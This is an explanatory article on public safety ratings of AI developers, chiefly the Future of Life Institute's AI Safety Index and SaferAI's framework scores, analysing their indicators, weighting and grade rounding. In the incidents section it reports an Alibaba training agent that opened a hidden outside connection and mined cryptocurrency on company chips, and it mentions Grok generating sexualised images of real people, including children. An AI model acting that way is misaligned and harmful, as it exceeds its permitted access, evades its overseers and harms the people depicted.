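# Public safety ratings and scorecards for AI developers

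## What a public safety rating is and who rates AI developers

A public safety rating is a letter, number, star count or level that sums up the evidence about a company or product. Crash-test stars do this for cars, and energy labels do something similar for the running costs of fridges. Since 2023, several nonprofits and university groups, and at least one person working alone, have rated the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The rater collects the evidence on the rated company and publishes the result. Ratings that also show their component scores are often called scorecards or indexes.

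People rely on these ratings because the evidence on whether an AI company is careful is in documents that few citizens could judge, even if they had time to read them. The most important are system cards and safety frameworks, which the companies write themselves.

### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's tests, abilities and known problems. System cards used to be short. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), by the software-testing consultancy Workroom Productions, found 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website that presents system cards as trading cards, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at "28k words", or about two hours of reading.

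System cards are long, but a bigger obstacle is that hardly anyone outside the field can tell whether their conclusions are right, even when those conclusions are easy to follow. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

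Comparing companies is harder still because developers often run different tests, and two that report the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may have used different versions, tools or settings (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, 2026). *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that developers also scatter their documentation over white papers, code repositories, system cards and blog posts, and that the largest gaps are in what they disclose about deception, invented facts and child safety.

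A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. It consists mostly of promises about future models, whereas a system card describes one existing model. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Frameworks usually center on if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree build a biological weapon, and promises to test its models for it. If a model comes close to having that ability, the developer must have stronger protections against theft and misuse in place before continuing.

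Companies' frameworks vary in how much they promise. METR found that all twelve included some safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities and eight set conditions for halting development. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but they can still rewrite it. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous level of ability.

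Without raters, a citizen who wanted to know whether a developer was careful would have to read its framework and its latest system card, compare the two, and then do the same for the next developer.

### From evidence to grade

Raters of cars, fridges and AI companies all take the same six steps. They choose what to rate, gather evidence, score indicators (single items of evidence), weight and combine the scores, apply cut-offs, and publish. Organisations describe these steps differently. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, counts four because it combines scoring, weighting and cut-offs into one step called grading.

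On 27 October 2023, shortly before an international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 best practices for AI developers, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, an early and simple AI rating hosted by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

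They rated only six written policies, not the conduct of the companies that wrote them. This limited the evidence they had to review, but it also meant that a company could lose points because of how it had drafted its policy. Anthropic scored poorly on the practices concerning input data, partly because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data, not training data in general. The Future of Life Institute now uses a wider range of evidence. For its 2026 index, it chose nine companies based on a public leaderboard of model quality, evidence of continued investment, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia must each have at least one. It then gathered public documents, press reports and outside test results, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

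The 2023 reviewers used each of the 42 practices as one indicator. Fifteen researchers gave a policy 2 points if it met the practice, 1 if it might have met it and 0 if it did not, and at least two people independently scored and checked each indicator. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too loosely. Their suspicion was reasonable, because an indicator that every company passes raises all the scores without distinguishing between companies.

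Each of the 42 practices was worth up to 2 points, and each company's total was converted to a percentage of the maximum 84. Giving every practice the same weight is a judgement, since it implies that no practice matters more than another. The total also hides how a company earned its points. A company with 50% might have met 21 practices and failed 21, or it might have earned a "maybe" on all 42. The reviewers blurred this distinction when they wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices, since 82% was a share of the points.

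Other raters handle weights differently. The Future of Life Institute groups indicators into domains, each with its own score, and lets each expert decide which indicators to stress within a domain. At SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, SaferAI's term for indicators. Experts who choose their own weights can respond to something nobody foresaw, while published weights let outsiders recalculate the score.

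The 2023 reviewers then converted the scores to letter grades. An A started at 90%, a B at 80%, and so on down to an F for scores below 50%.

| Company | Score (2023) | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | C |
| Amazon | 58% | E |
| Meta | 48% | F |

Each point out of 84 is worth 1.2 percentage points, so Meta missed an E by about two points, the difference between clearly failing and clearly meeting one practice. The last step was publication, and the reviewers were unusually open about their scoring. They put their spreadsheet online so that readers could change a score and see the effect on the totals.

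### Averages, weakest links and two kinds of scale

Adding up points, as the 2023 reviewers did, is a form of averaging, so a strong result in one area makes up for a weak one in another. The main alternative is the weakest-link rule, under which the worst serious failing sets the overall result. Choosing one method over the other can reverse a ranking.

Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, are scored out of 100 on testing, governance, incident reporting and security against theft. Alder gets 90 for the first three and 10 for security, while Birch gets 65 for everything. On a plain average, Alder leads 70 to 65. Under a strict weakest-link rule, which uses only the lowest score, Birch leads 65 to 10. Weighting can also put Birch ahead, by a smaller margin. If security counts three times as much as each of the other domains, Alder's average drops to 50 and Birch's stays at 65.

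Which result is fairer depends on whether the strengths make up for the weakness. If thieves copy Alder's most dangerous model, its excellent incident reports won't undo the theft, which favors rating by the weakest link. But that rule ignores most of what the rater has learned, and Alder could double the quality of its testing without changing its result. The rule also bases the whole result on one measurement, which may be a poor one. AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it therefore can't assess that spending. A low security score might reflect a lack of disclosure more than carelessness. The Institute averages twice, first over its reviewers and then over its six domains. A rater can also mix the methods, for instance by averaging the domains but capping the grade at D for any company that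 scores under 20 in one of them.

A rater can score a company on an absolute scale, against a fixed standard, or on a relative scale, against the other companies on the market. Suppose the cut-offs for A, B, C and D are 90, 80, 70 and 60, and a third developer, Cedar, averages 40. On the absolute scale, Alder gets a C, Birch a D and Cedar an F. On the relative scale, they rank first, second and third. If all three became careless and lost 20 points each, their ranking would stay the same, but they would all fail on the absolute scale.

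A relative scale helps someone choose among the products on offer, but not decide whether any of them is good enough. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers absolute standards to grade by, though listing the companies in order still ranks them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported both that Anthropic came first and that it received only a C+.

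A percentage score is absolute only if the rater has said what 100% would be. In the 2023 review, it meant that a policy clearly met all 42 practices. The meaning was less clear on AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the 2023 reviewers, later built by himself. He listed the things he thought developers should do for safety and scored leading companies on them. When he announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he admitted that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader liked the breakdown but asked him to drop the percentages, and then asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean.

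### Who rates AI developers

Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, so it is now more of a record than a live rating. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI have continued their ratings. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, rates how much companies disclose, not directly how safe they are. Gray Swan, a testing company, runs its own tests on individual models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives a percentage for each test, such as the 1.4% chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but does not combine the results.

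| Rater | What it rates | Type of evidence | Form of the result | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (AI Safety Index) | Safety practices of nine companies | Public documents, press reports, outside benchmarks, company survey | Letter grades, overall and for six domains | July 2026 |
| SaferAI | Companies' safety frameworks | The published frameworks | Percentage | July 2026 |
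| Stanford CRFM (Foundation Model Transparency Index) | Openness of 13 companies | Companies' own reports, or material the index team collected | Score out of 100 | December 2025 |
| Stein-Perlman (AI Lab Watch) | Safety practices of leading companies | Mostly public information | Percentages | September 2025 |
| Gray Swan (Frontier Hazard Tracker) | Individual models | Its own tests | Percentage for each test | December 2026 |

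Two more raters grade products that people use. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades the safety of AI systems under the name AILuminate, and Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents, assigns risk levels to chatbots and similar products. There are also one-off assessments, such as UC Berkeley's April 2026 assessment of risk management, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions. At the start of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still had the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index on its home page, but a newer one may come soon, since the 2024 and 2025 editions came out in November and December.

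These raters are less separate than they look in the table. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks part of its index, AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research for another part, and benchmark results from Stanford for a third, though its own reviewers do all the grading. Agreement between two of these ratings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent ones.

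These ratings all give the public a short result in place of a long record, as crash-test stars and energy labels have done for decades. They raise the same questions as those older schemes, including what readers gain from the short form, what a single grade leaves out, and how far a company can game its rating by raising the grade without becoming safer.

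## The AI Safety Index: letter grades from an expert panel

The AI Safety Index is a scorecard that the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The Institute's staff collect evidence on the leading AI companies, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign American school-style letter grades. The first edition, published in November 2024, covered six companies. The fourth and latest, the Summer 2026 edition, was published in July 2026 and covered nine. Anthropic came first in that edition with a C+, and three companies failed.

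The Index depends on expert judgement at nearly every step. Readers could redo the calculations in the 2023 review of safety policies, but nobody outside the Index's panel can work out why a company got a B instead of a C.

### How seven experts arrive at one grade

The Future of Life Institute sorts its 37 indicators into six domains, and each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
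|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, past incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies and limits severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
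| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for a model's behaviour, pledges signed, incident reports |

For each indicator, staff prepare a grading sheet with the facts about each company. They prefer the companies' own documents and use press reports mainly for practices that companies haven't disclosed. The amount of information varies greatly by company. On tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, the entry for Anthropic describes sessions in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7, plus four other kinds of test. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only the words "Not Mentioned".

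Staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades for Anthropic and OpenAI concern Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which both companies have since replaced. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation and the relevant parts of European and American state law. The Institute included Chinese regulation because Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, including drafts, while American companies publish voluntary promises. A reviewer who looked only for promises would give Chinese companies lower grades for working under a different system.

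The panel's seven members include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who runs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Each reviewer grades the domains closest to their expertise and gives every company one letter per domain. On the Institute's absolute scale for risk assessment, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. Each grade also describes how well the company controls serious harm, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but controls the dangers badly doesn't clearly fit any grade. Each reviewer has to decide whether testing or control matters more.

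The index converts letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds about 0.3 and a minus subtracts the same. A company's score in each domain is the average of its reviewers' grades, so a B, a C+ and a C from three reviewers give (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3, or 2.43. Its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

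If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each existential safety indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator 1/60. A company's plan for controlling superhuman AI would then count two and a half times as much as its signature on the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Reviewers can weight the indicators however they like, and readers can't tell how far those weights are from equal because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

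Confidentiality also hides disagreement among reviewers, since a B and a D average to the same grade as two Cs. The reviewers disagreed about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F, which here reflects missing evidence more than known misconduct.

### The Summer 2026 results

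The Future of Life Institute published these grades:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
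| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic earned its highest grade for sharing information with the public and its lowest for planning how to control future systems. The other leading companies show the same pattern. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for existential safety, and that they did better than the rest only because of their own research and their support for outside researchers.

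The top three companies share a C+ in risk assessment because of some common gaps. No company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much an AI system improves people's ability to do harm, on the model under review. Almost none had independent reviewers check their safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to its own internal use of a model, and that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A reviewer could reasonably give OpenAI credit for disclosing this but deduct it for finishing the testing so late.

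Governance grades depend on whether a company's conduct matches its policies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former insider from criticising it, and for other cases of suppressing dissent. xAI received a failing grade in current harms after its Grok chatbot produced very large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children.

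Some of the headline findings depend a good deal on which companies the Index includes. The Institute noted with some surprise that the company with the worst score was from Europe, a leader in AI regulation. But Mistral is the only European company in the Index, so its score is weak evidence about Europe as a whole. DeepSeek did not have a top-ten model when the Institute chose the companies in April 2026, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. The Index omits Microsoft and Amazon, which the 2023 reviewers rated.

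### Where one letter gives way to the next

OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C between the Winter 2025 edition, which the Future of Life Institute published that December, and the Summer 2026 edition, as its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C.

The cut-off for a C+ is 2.3, and OpenAI's score fell just below it. The Institute lists a value for each letter and calls these values grade boundaries, which suggests that a company must reach a letter's full value to get that letter. All 17 overall grades in the last two editions fit this rule. Rounding each score to the nearest letter would get nine of them wrong.

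The table compares the published Summer 2026 letters with the letters that rounding to the nearest letter would give. The last column shows the average of each company's six published domain letters.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026, nearest letter | Average of the six domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | 2.10 |
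| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D- | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D- | 0.23 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | F | 0.12 |

If the Institute rounded to the nearest letter instead of down, the same evidence would give Anthropic a B-, and only Mistral would fail, instead of three companies, one each from the US, China and Europe. Either rule is defensible. Rounding down treats a letter as a standard the company has reached, which suits an absolute scale. But the choice matters enough that a rater should state its rule, and the Institute seems to have applied its own inconsistently. Its results table gives OpenAI a C, while the paragraph above the table still gives it a C+ for the same score of 2.28.

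OpenAI lost its C+ by a small margin. Assuming five reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI received 30 grades. Raising one of them by a single step, say from a C to a C+, would add 0.06 to that domain's score and 0.01 to the overall score. Two such changes would restore the C+.

The last column shows the overall score recalculated from the published letters. Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, while its published score is 2.66. The difference arises because the Institute averaged the domain scores before converting them to letters. The conversion removes whatever each domain scored above its letter's cut-off, about 0.11 on average for Anthropic. All nine companies come out lower this way, as expected if the conversion always rounds down. The six lower-ranked companies all lose more than any of the top three, partly because each has at least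 one F, which can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7.

Letter grades can even reverse the order of two companies. Alibaba Cloud is ahead of Z.ai, 0.68 to 0.57, when scores are computed from the letters, but Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 in the underlying scores. The Institute also reports that Anthropic leads in five domains and OpenAI in risk assessment, though the two companies have the same letter in both risk assessment and existential safety. Their leads in those two domains must come from decimals that the results table omits. Publishing the domain scores beside the letters would fix both problems and still keep each reviewer's grades private.

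### What counts as evidence

Four of the nine indicators for current harms are collections of benchmarks, and no company's model led on all four. In the figures that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, Alibaba's model led on Stanford's HELM Safety tests with 0.98 out of 1, and Z.ai's led on Stanford's AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses improper requests. Anthropic's led on the other two. Meta's model had no result on any of the four, so the reviewers had only the other five indicators to go on when they gave Meta a D- in this domain.

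In the sheets, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on the social bias test, one of the five parts of HELM Safety, and an overall average of 0.87. The average is 0.87 only if the zero is left out, so whoever computed it probably took the zero for a failed test run. A reviewer in a hurry might mistake the zero for a finding about Gemini.

Five of the ten indicators under information sharing record whether a company has signed, submitted or answered something. They cover a report to the G7 countries, the EU code of practice, the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, the Institute's own survey, and a public statement on superintelligence. This evidence is easy for companies to produce, and in its key findings the Institute describes their stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

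Many of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. xAI, which had answered before, did not. Rewarding companies for answering makes sense, since they could otherwise hide weaknesses by staying silent. Still, answering a survey is not a safety measure, and the reward may be large enough to change a grade. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally and gave an A for answering and an F for silence, answering would add about 0.07 to the overall score, which is more than the 0.05 by which xAI missed a D-.

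The sheets' entry on Alibaba Cloud's incidents credits the company with emergency drills, a 24-hour duty roster and a tested way to withdraw a model worldwide. It cites the company survey as the source, but the Institute lists Alibaba Cloud among the companies that did not respond. Either the answer belongs to another company or the list is wrong. The reviewers graded from these sheets, so the error may have helped Alibaba Cloud a little.

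The superintelligence statement, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and under control. Z.ai's chief executive has signed it, as have fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of those three companies' leaders have. Here the Index measures whether a company's leaders share a view about policy. Signing doesn't change how a company tests its models, and a company that opposes the ban could still be very careful with them.

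### Two new indicators and the comparison over time

The Future of Life Institute describes the Index as a way to follow companies from one edition to the next, so it kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025. It also added two under current harms, one for major safety incidents and one for military use. A scorecard that ignored lawsuits over suicides and a chatbot that undressed people in photographs would be hard to take seriously, but the additions mean that the current harms grade no longer measures quite the same thing as it did in December.

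The incident sheet mixes very different kinds of events. For OpenAI it lists lawsuits that no court had decided. For Meta it includes a $375 million penalty from a New Mexico jury, which found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, not only its chatbots. For Mistral it lists the theft of the company's own source code. Alibaba Cloud's own researchers disclosed its incident in a paper. During a training run, one of their AI agents had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The reviewers credited Alibaba with handling it properly. The sheet does not adjust for the number of users, so a company with a popular chatbot will tend to have more incidents than a small rival whose product is just as risky.

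The reviewers' written comments explicitly weighed evidence on military use only for Anthropic, though most of the nine companies have or seek defence work. The *Washington Post* had reported that Anthropic's Claude may have helped select targets before a February 2026 American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 100 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the US military was still investigating when the Institute compiled its evidence. Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lost a contract as a result. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, saw a contradiction in ranking Anthropic first. There is no contradiction if readers take the Index as a comparison of practices across six domains, but they can easily take first place to mean "safest company" and miss the C+ beside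 it.

Anthropic's grade for current harms nevertheless rose to a B-, from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also rose in that domain, while Meta and DeepSeek fell. Nobody outside the panel can say how much of this came from the new indicators, newer benchmark results or changes in the reviewers' standards. The Institute could have separated these effects by asking reviewers for a second grade that left out the new indicators.

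Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66, but its letter grade rose in four domains and fell in the other two. In risk assessment it fell from a B to a C+, and OpenAI's grade fell by the same amount. The six indicators in that domain were the same in both editions, so the drops must come from the companies' conduct, new evidence or stricter reviewers. The panel also changed slightly when Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, joined for the Summer edition. Even with a written scale, grades are absolute only to the extent that reviewers interpret the scale the same way each time.

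Larger score changes are easier to trust. Between the two editions, xAI's score fell by 0.52 points and DeepSeek's by 0.55, far more than a few one-step grade changes could explain. Meta's score rose by 0.22 after it published a more detailed safety framework and answered the survey, and it moved from sixth place to fourth.

### A rater that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issues it rates companies on. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the Index among its recent projects, beside the Pro-Human AI Declaration and Protect What's Human. In its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025*, the Winter results appear just above an attack on a White House order against state AI laws. When the Summer edition came out, Axios quoted the Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, describing the companies as "sprinting toward a cliff". Readers of news stories may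 not learn any of this. For example, the headline of an AFP story in Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), identifies the Institute only as a "think tank".

The double role could affect the grades in a few places. The Institute gave existential safety its own domain, although leading governance frameworks do not address it explicitly. The best grade in that domain is a D+, which pulls down the average of every company near the top. The Institute also included the superintelligence statement and an indicator for how companies engage with AI safety laws. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for changing its position on a bill in Illinois.

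Some reviewers are also advocates. The Institute says it chose panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and one of the grading sheets records which company leaders signed it. Neither of them necessarily graded the domain that sheet covers, since reviewers grade only some domains and the Institute doesn't publish who graded which.

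However, the Institute publishes its full evidence sheets with links to the sources, so companies and critics can check them for errors or slanted summaries. The graders do not work for the Institute, but it influences the grades by choosing the indicators and wording the scales. That probably affects how low the grades are more than how the companies rank. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in most domains, including ones like risk assessment that have little to do with any campaign.

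### Admitted limits, companies' answers and the case for the Index

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. It relies mostly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume their official reports are true. It treats benchmark scores as a minimum rather than a complete assessment, and one reviewer described the current harms domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Safety culture may get too little credit because it is hard to document. The Institute also notes a tension between letting experts choose their own emphasis and keeping grades consistent.

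The assumption that official reports are true is the most serious of these. It favors companies that publish a lot about themselves, and Anthropic's lead is partly due to how long and detailed its publications are. The detail is valuable because outsiders can compare it with what happens later. But between editions, nobody at the Institute can go into a company to check whether it follows the procedures in its framework.

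The survey is the companies' main chance to make their case before the reviewers grade them. In their answers, which the Institute publishes, Anthropic and Meta described their safety frameworks as substantially implemented, and OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. By answering, OpenAI gave the reviewers evidence against itself, which companies that ignored the survey did not do. The grading sheets also include companies' public statements about particular incidents. Google pointed out that Character.AI, the chatbot company in several lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, is a separate business that runs its own models. Meta accused New Mexico's attorney general of picking documents selectively. On the Minab strike, the Institute quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not know how the military had used Claude but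 maintained that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

The Institute argues that the Index is needed because a company's own account of its safety is not enough, and scattered promises are useful to the public only when someone compares them. The survey supports this argument. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the Institute's announcement of the Winter edition, Cumming (2025) called the survey responses from five leading companies a win for transparency. For the Summer edition, the Institute also used the survey to describe whistleblowing arrangements at Google DeepMind and Meta, which have not published their policies. The companies would probably not have given such answers to a rater with no standing among them.

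In public, the reviewers have defended the low grades more than the method. In remarks the Institute published with the Summer edition, Russell said companies had backed away from promises to release new systems only with safety measures to match, and Krueger called their lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Both criticisms are of the whole industry, which is consistent with no company getting above a C+.

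They give less support to the ranking. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If that is right, the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 is some evidence of how the two companies test, document and govern their models, but much weaker evidence of which is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

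## SaferAI's ratings: a percentage for a company's safety framework

SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, scores one document from each company, its safety framework, as a percentage. In the ratings that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%.

SaferAI considers much less evidence than the AI Safety Index but is more open about its scoring. It publishes all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of 12 companies), each with the passage it is based on, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

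### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had made the promise but not kept it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. These eight have no scores, so the lowest-ranked company is Cohere, which published a thin framework, rather than a company that published none.

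The criteria come from an earlier proposal, led by SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos, for adapting risk management practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. SaferAI groups them into four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the rating, however many criteria it has.

| Domain | Criteria | What SaferAI looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Ways of finding known and unknown risks, and accounts of how each could lead to harm |
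| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | The most risk the company will accept, and measurable thresholds for staying below it |
| Risk treatment | 21 | Security against theft, safeguards against misuse, control of the model itself, monitoring |
| Risk governance | 20 | Who decides, who can object and who checks |

In the second domain, SaferAI wants each company to state its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept, as a probability and a severity. No company has done this. The paper's example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The company should then match its warning signs with measurable protections, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards may succeed. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't specify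 what probability of such harm it would consider too high.

SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that companies should put numbers on risk because they already choose a risk tolerance without admitting it. Two people arguing about whether a model's protections are good enough will eventually have to discuss how likely a disaster is, and whether a 5% chance of one is acceptable. Leaving out the number only hides their disagreement. One objection is that nobody can estimate such chances well. SaferAI responds that the first estimates for nuclear power were also poor, but making them attracted outside critics who helped improve them. The comparison is limited because older industries also learned from accidents, and some AI accidents might be too large to learn from.

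SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions a subject gets 0%, one that barely mentions it gets 10%, and one that covers it moderately, with important gaps, gets 50%. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks more precision is needed there, for example to distinguish no coverage from almost none.

SaferAI also scores firm wording, such as "we will", higher than vague wording, such as "we may consider", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it only says it might do.

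For some criteria, SaferAI scores a company in two ways and keeps the higher score. For safeguards against misuse, the first score depends on how precisely the company describes its safeguards (60%) and how well it shows that they are sufficient (40%). The second depends on verification by outsiders. Anthropic got 50% for description and 25% for sufficiency, a weighted average of 40%, and 10% for outside verification, so its score is 40%. This method lets a company earn credit for independent checks even if its public promises are weak. So far, outside verification has not changed any company's score for security or misuse, because no company got more than 25% for it in either area.

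One researcher scored the first three domains and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team repeated the process until few disagreements were left. This should make the scores more consistent, but the final scores don't show how often careful readers disagree about the same sentence.

### One domain in numbers

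The Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's criteria in its own index, published SaferAI's governance scores for five companies in July 2025. The table shows how Anthropic's 20 scores combine into a single score.

| Group (weight) | Scores for each criterion, in % | Group average | Points towards the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making (25%) | Named risk owners 25, risk committee 0, release rules 75, incident procedures 75 | 43.8 | 10.9 |
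| Advice and challenge (20%) | Risk officer 75, advisory committee 10, risk tracking 50, people who can object 25, reports to the board 50, central risk team 0 | 35.0 | 7.0 |
| Audit (20%) | Internal 25, external 75 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Oversight (20%) | Board committee 25, body outside the board 75 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Culture (10%) | Leaders' tone 50, risk culture 50, freedom to speak up 90 | 63.3 | 6.3 |
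| Transparency (5%) | On risks 50, on governance 75, sharing with peers and governments 90 | 71.7 | 3.6 |

The points in the last column add up to just under 48, and the sheet gives 48%. Governance is a quarter of the rating, so it contributes about 12 points to Anthropic's total. SaferAI averages at every level, so Anthropic's 90% for letting staff speak up partly offsets its 0% for having no central risk team.

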